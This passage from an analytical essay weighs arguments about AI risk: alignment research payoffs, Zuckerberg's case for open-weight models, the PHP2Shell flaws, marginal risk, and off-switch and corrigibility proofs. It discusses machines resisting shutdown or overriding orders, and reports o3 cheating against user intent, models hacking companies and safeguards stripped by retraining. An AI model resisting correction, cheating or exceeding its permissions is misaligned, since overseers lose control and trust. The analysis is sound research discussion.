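| Net gain from working on alignment | −1 | 399 | −1 |

The fatalist is right about the columns at each end, where alignment is easy or hopeless. But on these numbers, the work is worthwhile if the intermediate scenario has a probability above 1/400, or 0.25%. To reject the work, someone would have to be more than 99.75% sure that alignment was easy or hopeless.

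Even the −1 for the hopeless case may be too low, because it assumes that people will build superintelligence whatever the research finds. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that if the pessimistic scenario were true, its job would be to gather the evidence and raise the alarm so that the world could avoid building dangerous systems. Failed safety research would then be valuable as evidence of the danger. Anthropic also warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed, so we can't tell from good results with today's models which column we are in.

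The company's leaders now put more weight on how people build AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. In September, he had already called for companies to slow down so that work on preventing risks could catch up.

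If Amodei is right, whether alignment is easy or hopeless depends partly on what people choose to do. The same technical problem may be manageable with ten years and impossible with two, so a decision to race can itself move the world from the intermediate column to the hopeless one. A racer who says that alignment is probably hopeless anyway ignores how racing changes the odds, like a smoker who says that he will probably get cancer anyway.

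Not everyone at Anthropic is as confident that its choices will be good enough. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly supported him. Curi and colleagues quote Hubinger's personal estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade. He believes the company is trying its best, but he wrote that it does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is not clearly on track to get one.

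## The argument that open models are safe against accidents and against attackers

A company that has built a powerful model must also decide who gets a copy. Some companies keep their best models on their own servers, where customers can use them but can't take them away. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, defended open release in July 2024 in an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He expected open models to be safer than closed ones, and he gave a reason for each kind of harm that an AI might do:

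- Unintentional harm, which the people running the model don't want. Openness is safer because outsiders can examine the model and find its faults.
- Intentional harm
  - by individuals and small groups. Openness is safer because governments and big institutions will have models of the same generation, and far more computing power to run them on.
  - by large actors such as hostile states. Closing the models won't keep them out of China's hands, because China can steal them, and it will hold back everyone else.

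Zuckerberg defines unintentional harm to include everything from bad health advice to science-fiction disasters in which an AI ruins humanity by pursuing some goal. In his argument, openness is the better choice for all three kinds of harm, so it seems unnecessary to know which kind is most likely. He distinguished the kinds of harm and gave the reasons himself. Only the last step, which turns them into a dominance argument, is a reconstruction.

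The branches cover almost every case, if a criminal gang counts as either small or large. But each end point covers very different situations, and his reasons apply to only some of them.

### Faults in copies that nobody can recall

Zuckerberg based his argument about accidents on the record of open-source software, whose code anyone can read. "Historically, open-source software has been more secure for this reason," he wrote, in a passage that TIME quoted. A model's weights are harder to inspect than code, because they are billions of numbers and researchers understand only a little of what those numbers do.

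Making code public does not ensure that people read it. In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, caused worldwide alarm. PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites, and its code is public. Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that the flaws had been in the code for more than a decade.

Outsiders learn things from open models that they couldn't learn otherwise. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, for example, used openly available models to study how reinforcement learning affects cheating. So Zuckerberg may well be right that people find faults sooner in an open model. But someone also has to remove those faults, and a closed model has an advantage there because its developer can replace the model for every user at once.

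Suppose researchers find a dangerous fault in an open model after two months, and would have needed six months to find it in a closed one. The closed model's users all run the faulty version for six months. The open model's developer publishes a correction after two, but a share s of users keep the old copy. Over two years, the average user of the open model runs the faulty version for 2 + 22s months. The open model is safer only if s is below 4/22, or about 18%. Anyone who wants the fault, perhaps because it makes the model easier to misuse, will keep the old copy.

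Nobody knows what s is for real models, but old copies are hard to track down. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China jointly investigated American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their chairmen, both Republicans, write that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Replacing such a model can take months of work.

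An accident with a capable model can now be serious. Fortune (2026) reports at least three occasions on which AI models, including one of Meta's, hacked other companies. After its own incidents, Anthropic could add live monitors to the models on its servers. Meta can't do that for a model running on someone else's computer. It can distribute safety filters with the model, and Zuckerberg's essay recommends them, but each user decides whether to switch them on.

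### Small attackers and smaller defenders

Zuckerberg's reason for not fearing small attackers comes from his experience with social networks, where Meta's powerful AI systems catch people who have weaker ones. But Meta is one of the richest companies in the world. A clinic or a town council may have the same open model as its attacker and nobody with the time to run it. The argument about small attackers therefore needs to separate at least two cases, attacks on larger targets and attacks on targets of similar size.

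Open release may also change the number of attackers. Suppose that with closed models, small groups launch 100 serious attacks a year and 10% succeed. Suppose also that open models help defenders cut the success rate to 5% but attract new attackers. If there are then 300 attacks, 15 succeed instead of 10, so there is more harm even though each attack is less likely to succeed. At these success rates, openness is safer only if the number of attacks less than doubles.

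Attackers also need only one way in. Say a computer system has 100 flaws, and its owner finds and fixes each with a probability of 95%. An attacker who independently finds each flaw with a probability of only 10% has about a 39% chance of finding at least one that the owner missed. But Zuckerberg's argument is strongest when both sides run the same model, because their searches will probably turn up many of the same flaws, and an owner with more computing power may find everything the attacker can.

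Server owners still have to install the fixes. If they fix half of the remaining vulnerable servers each week, an attacker who needs four weeks to learn how to exploit a flaw can attack about 6% of the servers that had it. If AI reduces that time to one week, the attacker can attack half of them, even though the owners install fixes as quickly as before.

Developers train models to refuse to help with attacks, but users can retrain an open model to comply. The House chairmen put the cost of stripping the safeguards from a leading Chinese open-weight model at a few thousand dollars of computing power. Developers can't solve this by leaving out the dangerous knowledge either, according to Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, because a model that can find and repair security flaws can also exploit them.

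In an assessment looking ahead to 2027, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that capable open-source models probably make it easier to build tools for both attack and defence. In November 2026 the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

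This is good evidence that attacking has become cheaper, but it doesn't measure how much open models contributed, because some of the attackers were using resold access. The agency's remark about good practice gives Zuckerberg some support, since it means that ordinary precautions can work. But it assumes that everyone follows the advice, and the organisations that attackers get into often haven't.

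South Korea provides a more direct example. In late September and early October 2026, somebody broke into several of its largest banks and other financial institutions. The House chairmen cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source security-testing tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Zuckerberg expected large institutions like these banks to hold off smaller attackers with the help of similar models. The reports don't establish that the attacker would have failed with a closed model, and a few break-ins don't show how many attacks the banks' own AI has stopped.

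### The race to fix PHP

The PHP flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), from the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, gives a frank history of them. One of the foundation's developers noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024. Nobody then knew how to exploit it, and every proposed repair had drawbacks. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a repair, causing a delay that the foundation calls "a structural failure".

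On 11 August 2026, OpenAI and Calif, a security firm auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, separately reported the same underlying fault, which let attackers take over servers. The PHP Foundation had people working on a fix around the clock and through weekends. It gave the fix to the biggest web hosts before publishing it on 21 October, 71 days after the first reports.

The flaws almost stayed secret until the patches came out. Their reference numbers began to circulate online on 20 October, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to use the flaws to 17 October. Whittaker suggests that a few skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. By 22 October there had been millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had yet worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated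 than expected to exploit’, BSI says*).

Some attacks later succeeded. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported on 28 October that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls in attacks on targets in four countries and had got into a network connected to the US government. In November PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, writes that one of these resulted from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell.

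The expected wave of mass break-ins had still not come by the end of October. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. It may have, but we would also expect no disaster if the early fixes had worked. Whittaker credits the secrecy, which gave the biggest hosts time to prepare, and the luck that these flaws were hard to exploit.

Both sides of the debate about openness can cite this case, but both should do so carefully. Defenders used AI to find the flaws and released most of a repair before most attackers could act, as Zuckerberg would hope. But the AI tools that the foundation names came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and one was Claude Mythos, a model from the family that Anthropic had at first kept from general release. If an equally capable open model had been available in August, anyone could have used it to search PHP's public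 code for flaws during those 71 days. The success therefore supports giving defenders a powerful model before releasing it to others, an option missing from Zuckerberg's comparison.

Schneier on Security expects restrictions of this kind to help for "a few months at best", because open models will catch up. That was long enough for the biggest web hosts, but it won't be for the owners of servers that still run outdated versions of PHP, or for a small team with more work than it can handle. Between July and October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI had made reports much easier to produce, but people still made every decision and worked on every repair.

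### States that could steal a closed model

Zuckerberg argued that closing a model wouldn't keep it from large actors, because a model fits on a thumb drive and most technology companies are poorly prepared for spies.

If a hostile state has probability t of stealing a closed model, publishing the weights raises its chance of getting the model from t to 100%. If the only goal is to keep the model from hostile states, closing it is at least as good as opening it for any value of t, which is a small dominance argument for closed models. Zuckerberg therefore needs the second half of his reason, that closing the model disadvantages everyone else. Let D be the damage if a hostile state has the model and G be what everyone else gains from openness. Openness is better if G is greater than (1 − t)D. If theft is 90% likely, G has to be more than a tenth of D. Easy theft strengthens the case for openness,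 but that case still depends on how G compares with D.

Stealing a model also takes time, and not every hostile government has spies as capable as China's. If the model is published, even the poorest of these governments can get it on the day of release.

The House report supports Zuckerberg's doubts about closed models on grounds he didn't mention. It cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from leading American models and copy their abilities, so a rival can learn a good deal from a model without stealing its weights. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks without human help. It was about as good at this as Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been thought too dangerous for general release, so keeping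 it closed had delayed wider access to such abilities by five months at most.

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen's 12 recommendations include starting an American open-weight initiative and barring Chinese models from federal contract work. The chairmen want American companies to have a cheap, open alternative to models that may carry Beijing's influence, which is close to what Zuckerberg recommended in 2024. But this is an argument about whose open models people should use. Their investigation covered the risks of Chinese models and didn't compare a world of open models with a world of closed ones.

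### Marginal risk

Zuckerberg also proposed judging a model's harm against a baseline, the damage people could already do with what they find through Google. This is a version of the marginal risk test, which counts only the harm a release adds to what people can already do. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes two baselines from an earlier policy brief, closed models and existing technology.

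Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure. To assess attacks on small banks, for example, an analyst would specify who attacks and how, estimate how often this happens without open models, and find out how well existing defences stop it. The analyst would then look for evidence of the risk open models add, consider how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and state the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found the research on cyberattacks, biological weapons and other kinds of misuse too thin to measure the marginal risk.

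The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reached a similar view that July, in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and advised the government to keep watching for signs of danger. Both judgements were about the models of 2024, and neither meant that open models were harmless.

By 2025 developers were testing for marginal risk before release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes a test that OpenAI ran while preparing its open-weight model gpt-oss. Its researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The altered copy did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, and it added little to what other open models could already do. The test was sensible because it covered the case in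 which somebody removes the safeguards, but it was limited to the removal methods that OpenAI's researchers thought of.

The result of such a test depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose that an amateur attacker succeeds 2% of the time with a search engine, 10% with a closed model whose owner may catch him, and 12% with an open model. The open model then adds ten percentage points compared with the search engine, but only two compared with the closed model.

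If the baseline is whatever open models already exist, it also rises with every release. Twelve models that each increase the expected harm by 10% will together more than triple it, though each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks released up to then, so it added risk relative to that baseline. Its release then raised the baseline for everybody. An American company that published an equally capable model today would add much less risk, because attackers can already download Zhipu's.

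### The cases that closed models leave out

The argument that companies should keep every powerful model closed is also a dominance argument, and it fails too. Thieves can take a closed model's weights, competitors can copy its abilities, and criminals can resell access to it. Its owner also doesn't catch everyone who misuses it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in a summary of Anthropic's reports on misuse, describes a state-sponsored group that turned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into an autonomous attack platform. Anthropic at least detected this. The firm also warns that skilled attackers may choose open models because nobody is watching, so Anthropic's figures probably understate what the best attackers do.

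Closed models also leave a few companies in control of a technology that everyone else may come to depend on. If one of those companies or its government abused that power, people would wish they had their own copies. Outside researchers can study a closed model only on the owner's terms. The "closed" row omits these consequences, which are as serious in their way as the ones missing from Zuckerberg's.

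One difference between the rows is that a company can publish a closed model later, but it can't take back an open one. An opinion piece in The Hill makes this point against Meta, adding that the company can't see what people do with the models it releases. How much this difference matters depends on what somebody would learn by waiting. Suppose releasing a model now instead of in six months gains 1, and there is a 10% chance that the model has a flaw that would do damage of L once released. If six months of testing would certainly reveal the flaw, waiting is better when L is above 10. If testing would reveal only half of such flaws, L has to be above 20. If nobody studies the model in the meantime, waiting only postpones the damage.

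Zuckerberg no longer treats openness as right in every case. Meta published the weights of two Llama 4 models in April 2025, but that July he wrote that it would have to be careful in choosing what to open-source (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes him as saying that he expects Meta to remain a leader in open source but still not to release everything. One reason he gave was that real superintelligence would raise "a whole different set of safety concerns". In April 2026, Meta launched its model Muse Spark without publishing the weights.

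In August 2026 he argued for openness again in another essay, which called open source a better path for the fair development of AI and warned against concentrating control of superintelligence in too few hands, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, asked in reply what made Meta think that anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". Aguirre wants governments to pause advanced AI and steer companies towards tools that people can control. If he is right that nobody could control a superintelligence, neither Meta's openness nor its competitors' secrecy would make one safe, and comparing only open and closed development leaves out the option of not building it.

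## The proof that a machine gains by letting people switch it off

People could control a superintelligence much more easily if it let them switch it off. In 1951 Alan Turing imagined keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". But the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that a machine with almost any goal, even fetching coffee, has a reason to keep running, because it can't reach the goal once it is off.

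*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) describes a machine that would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. The machine tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It has a plan whose value to her is U, which she knows but the machine doesn't. The machine can carry out the plan without asking, which brings U, or switch itself off, which brings 0. It can also tell her the plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off. If she decides correctly, waiting is at least as good as either alternative. The researchers state this dominance argument in full and prove it.

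### Why waiting is the best choice

Suppose the machine thinks there is an 80% chance that its plan is worth +10 to the person and a 20% chance that it is worth −10.

| | The plan is good | The plan is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 10 | −10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | 10 | 0 |

The expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 if the machine acts, 0 if it switches itself off, and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 if it lets the person decide. Letting the person decide weakly dominates the other two options, so it would still be the best choice if the probabilities were different.

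The general proof is nearly as short. A person who decides correctly approves the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the result is max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true on average, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for expected value. The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. Waiting is strictly better if the machine gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative.

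In the example, the machine gains 2 by asking because the person prevents an expected loss of 2. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) retells a case of Russell's in which an assistant called Rob is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking without asking is then worth 10 on average, and asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob should still ask, but the gain falls from 8 to 0.5.

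Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their proof to a theorem about the value of information. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, free information never makes a decision worse on average. In the off-switch game, the machine learns from the person's decision whether U is positive. It would learn nothing from a lightning strike that cut the power, so it would have no reason to leave itself exposed to lightning. A machine that is certain of U doesn't learn anything from the person either. If it is sure that its plan is worth 10, waiting is only as good as acting, and is worse if it has any drawback.

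Designers can't solve this by making the machine as unsure as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a machine that was less sure than the evidence warranted had more reason to wait but was less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

The proof also assumes independence, meaning that asking does not change how likely the plan is to be good for the person. Neth notes that Rob's proposal might change what Alice wants, and that Rob may have a reason to make her preferences easier to satisfy. Her ability to switch Rob off would not solve that problem, because she might no longer want to use it.

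### People who make mistakes

The table assumes that the person always decides correctly. Suppose instead that she errs with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 10 = 8 − 10e.

This is more than the 6 for acting only if e is below 0.2. More generally, when a good plan gains as much as a bad one loses, and the machine thinks its plan is probably good, it should wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the machine thinks it is itself:

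| Machine's confidence in its plan | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Person's error rate must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10e | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 − 10e | 20% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 1% |

A machine has more reason to wait for a person's decision when a bad plan would do more harm. If a bad plan would be worth −500 instead of −10, a machine that is 99% confident in its plan should wait for anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time. But this helps only if the machine recognises how bad the plan could be.

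Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool alone. They also model an adult who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. With one setting of their formula, she approves a plan worth 10 to her about 88% of the time and a plan worth 1 only 55% of the time. Such mistakes do little to weaken the case for waiting for her decision. But people may also misjudge plans that are too complicated for them, and some of those plans will matter a great deal. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to other beliefs and other kinds of irrationality. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a machine dealing with a fallible person keeps its switch working only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty alone isn't always enough.

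Alice's answers may have to be very accurate for Rob to defer to her. With the hotel range of −10 to 90, Neth calculates that Rob should book without asking if her answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of being misleading. She might be lying or deceiving herself, or Rob might mishear her. Good's theorem still gives a machine like Rob a reason to listen, since information remains useful, but not always a reason to obey. With an error rate of 2%, Rob would book whatever Alice answered.

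Neth's further objection applies even if people never make mistakes. Good's theorem assumes that the machine maximises expected value and is certain to revise its beliefs correctly. A machine that gives special weight to the worst case, or that suspects its own reasoning may fail, can sometimes rationally refuse free information.

Asking also takes time, and the proof leaves out any loss from the delay. If waiting for an answer lowers the payoff by 2 in the first example, the machine gains nothing by asking. In the more confident version of the hotel case, a loss of 0.5 is enough to cancel the gain.

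### Should a robot obey a bad order?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who gives a robot a series of orders. She knows what she wants but doesn't always choose the best way to get it. The paper compares a robot that does whatever she orders with one that uses all her orders so far to estimate what she wants, then acts on that estimate. If the second robot's model of her is right, it does at least as well as the first on average, and better if she makes mistakes. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

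So a robot can do better by not always obeying, but this advantage depends on its model of what the person cares about. Milli and colleagues tested what happens when that model is wrong. In their simulations, each action had ten features that the person might care about. When the robot's model left some out, the robot obeyed too little and could do worse than one that always obeyed. For instance, a cleaning robot whose model omits its owner's dislike of noise might treat her orders to slow down as mistakes. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still eventually gained the full advantage.

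Milli and colleagues also propose a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first few orders while checking whether they fit its model. If they don't, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, a trial period of ten orders improved the results of robots whose models lacked features and did no lasting harm to the others. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

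### A machine that is wrong about what people value

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers mistakes in the machine itself. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the theory behind the off-switch game, a machine learns a person's goals from what she does. Carey's machine chooses between a cautious act worth 1 and a risky act worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has put a plus sign where a minus sign should be, so the machine counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54.

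The faulty machine takes the risky act whatever the person orders. In 5% of cases, this causes the loss of 50, which reduces the expected value by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. The person therefore does worse on average than if she had never used the machine.

Letting her order a shutdown doesn't help if the machine obeys only when its own calculation favours obeying. The faulty machine calculates that it will do a great deal of good by carrying on, so it treats her order as a mistake. If the machine always obeys a shutdown order, she can ask for the cautious act and shut the machine down if it does something else. She then gets 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

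The original theorem is still true, but it assumes that the machine reasons from correct beliefs about what the person might want. Carey's machine has a wrong number in its decision table. People most need an off switch when the designers have made a mistake like this, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. Carey calls such theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can check thoroughly and that works even if the rest of the program is full of errors. The machine must also have no reason to interfere with the module, and Carey doesn't solve that problem.

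The safeguard proposed by Milli and colleagues wouldn't catch every mistake either. Carey imagines a machine whose model treats two different actions, one good and one bad, as the same. Whenever the person chooses the good action, the machine counts its prediction as perfect, so it passes the safeguard's test and then takes the bad action.

### When the machine has nothing left to learn

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the machine can learn about U only from the person's decision. The table therefore leaves out a row for a machine that could find out U in some other way, perfectly and without any loss of value, and then decide for itself. That would be worth 8, the same as waiting for a person who never errs. If she errs 5% of the time, waiting is worth only 7.5. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the same point, that the case for deference depends on how the machine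 can get its information.

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a version of this objection in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. A machine defers because people know something it doesn't. Once it has learned everything it can from them, it has no further reason to defer. A clever machine can also foresee this, so it may prefer to keep running now so that it can act on what it learns later.

This would be harmless if the machine were bound to learn what people really want. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a machine that isn't. It wants to fill the universe with paper clips in humanity's favourite colour. It doesn't know the colour, so it has a reason to pay attention to people until somebody tells it that the colour is red. The machine was uncertain and willing to learn only about a detail of a terrible goal.

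Russell replied that the objection rests on a misunderstanding of the proposal. A machine could become certain of such a goal only if its designers had initially given every better goal a probability of zero. They should start it with a wide range of possible goals, and it would then act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He added that "do nothing, keep observing" is itself a plan that people might object to, for instance if the machine is blocking a railway line. Unless the machine is certain what they would decide, the theorem still implies that it should ask. Another complaint was that designers would now have to specify a perfect method of learning values instead of the values themselves. Russell answered that this is real progress, since writing down a method for finding square roots is far easier than guessing the square root of a number with a trillion digits.

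Yudkowsky accepted that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than the values themselves. But he argued that the machine can stop deferring while it is still uncertain, as long as it expects that further evidence won't be worth the effort of collecting. He thinks every learning rule that anyone now knows how to write would leave the machine with a goal far from what people value. If somebody did find a perfect rule, the machine would do what people want, but it still wouldn't let them edit the rule.

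People's behaviour is also an unreliable guide to their wishes. The writer at Astral Codex Ten had rewritten his article several times in one day, but he didn't want to spend his life deleting paragraphs. A machine that assumed people wanted whatever they did would grow more confident in its mistakes as it collected more evidence.

Even a perfectly rational person's actions may not reveal her goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what a machine can learn when one action suits two goals. Suppose a cook who wants bread has to fetch flour first, while a cook who wants cake is equally likely to start with flour or eggs. A machine that is 80% sure a cook wants cake sees her fetch flour. Its confidence falls only to 67%, even if she wants bread and has made no mistake.

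Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two sides differ over whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Russell argued that a small error would be tolerable, since a machine that gave people 99.9% of what they could have had would still serve them far better than they could serve themselves. That is true of an error measured by how much people would lose, but Yudkowsky is worried about a machine learning rules that look nearly right and lead to something dreadful. The theorem can't settle this because it assumes the machine's beliefs about human values are already sound.

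### When the machine knows more

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, keep the machine well-meaning and the person rational, and change only what each of them knows. A person wants to delete some files, and her assistant has obtained a piece of code for the job. She knows whether her operating system is old or new, and the assistant knows which system the code was written for. Running the code has these results:

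| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old system | 3 | −5 |
| She has the new system | −1 | 5 |

All four cells are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Suppose the assistant always waits for her decision. If she has the old system, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. If she has the new one, the average is 2, so she agrees. The expected value of always waiting is therefore (−1 + 5)/4, or 1.

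They can do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and consults her only about new code. She agrees if she has the new system and refuses if she has the old one. The expected value rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 7/4. The assistant does best by sometimes acting without asking her, even though it wants exactly what she wants and she never reasons badly.

The original theorem fails here because the person no longer knows U. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the machine can always defer to her without loss if she knows everything relevant that it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that she knows.

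The assistant could fix this by telling her which code it has. She could then make the right decision in every cell, for an expected value of (3 + 5)/4, or 2, and the assistant could always wait. But this is reliable only if the assistant can tell her everything relevant. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which allowing one more possible message makes a machine go from always waiting to waiting very rarely. In another of their examples, giving the person more information makes the machine consult her less, because the two can then coordinate on a better plan that involves less asking.

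Garber and colleagues don't know how often such cases occur outside their examples. They also question whether the machine's choice is always desirable, even when it gets the highest score, because the score may leave out some of what people care about. Someone might reasonably accept a score of 1 instead of 7/4 in return for always having the final say.

### Obedience without uncertainty

The off-switch game makes a machine corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or turn it off, by making it unsure of its goal. Several recent proposals try other methods. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that shows why this is hard. Under certain conditions, including consistent preferences, a machine will try to prevent a shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will cause the shutdown itself if it prefers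 the reverse. In the off-switch game, the machine leaves the switch alone because it expects 8 with the person in charge and only 6 without her. A design that doesn't rely on uncertainty has to give the machine another reason to prefer a working switch.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi gives the machine several values in a strict order of priority, so that a lower-ranked value matters only when the options are tied on every higher-ranked one. No amount of success at the task can make up for a loss on a higher-ranked safety value. He proves that a small set of such values makes a machine corrigible in Garber and colleagues' version of the off-switch game. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a method for turning any goal into one that accepts changes. It points out that the off-switch result applies only to a machine that is already trying to serve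 a person's interests, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) examines when a machine should consult people whose time is limited. This makes it relevant to the burden of asking, which the original proof assumes is zero. It doesn't require the machine to be unsure of what people want or to learn their wishes.

### How far the proof applies to language models

Today's language models meet some of the proof's conditions. They understand ordinary instructions well, so they can learn a lot from a person's approval or refusal. In a conversation, they can also easily ask a question. These conditions are harder to meet when a model works alone for hours. Each question may hold up the work until somebody answers, and the model may have read thousands of files that its user has never seen, as in the case Garber and colleagues describe.

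The conditions about the machine's motives are the most doubtful. The proof assumes a machine that aims at what is good for a person, keeps an accurate set of probabilities for what that might be, and chooses the act with the highest expected value. Neth observes that nothing in the design of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the model's answers score well, and Astral Codex Ten notes that this process has no natural place to insert uncertainty about values. Russell replied that future systems might combine such networks with parts that people can program directly. If they do, the theorem could guide the design of those parts.

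Models' behaviour so far also fits the theory badly. OpenAI's o3 cheated in ways it could recognise as contrary to the user's intent, and Claude Mythos 5 carried on despite evidence that its target was real. A machine like the one in the proof would have treated such evidence as a reason to stop and ask.

Developers can instead train a model to defer, by rewarding it for accepting correction and penalising it for avoiding shutdown. *The Veto Variable* attributes this idea to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and presents it as a strong reply to the view that capable machines will resist human control. A model trained this way might stop when told to without working out whether stopping is best, so a mistake in its picture of human values need not matter. But developers then have to rely on the habit persisting in situations the training didn't include, which the off-switch theorem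 doesn't guarantee.

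## How to find a missing branch and judge whether it matters

People reading a list of possibilities tend to overlook what it omits, even when warned that it is incomplete. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. It used a fault tree, a diagram that branches from a failure into its possible causes. The failure was a car that wouldn't start, and the full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine trouble, mischief and "all other problems".

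One group of students saw the full tree, and two other groups saw trees with three branches removed. All the students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch would cause. The experimenters warned them that the named branches probably didn't cover everything. They later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
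|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column is the total that people with the full tree gave to the removed branches and "all other problems". The students who saw the first shortened tree moved only about 16% of the missing share into "all other problems" and gave most of the rest to the battery and the fuel system. The mechanics moved about 41%, which is a good deal better, though the groups were small. Slovic and colleagues nevertheless call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all.

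"Should have had" needs some caution, because the experimenters compared one group's guesses with another's rather than with a garage's records. At least one group must be wrong, but it may be the students with the full tree, who may have overestimated its branches.

### Why a possibility seems likelier once it has a name

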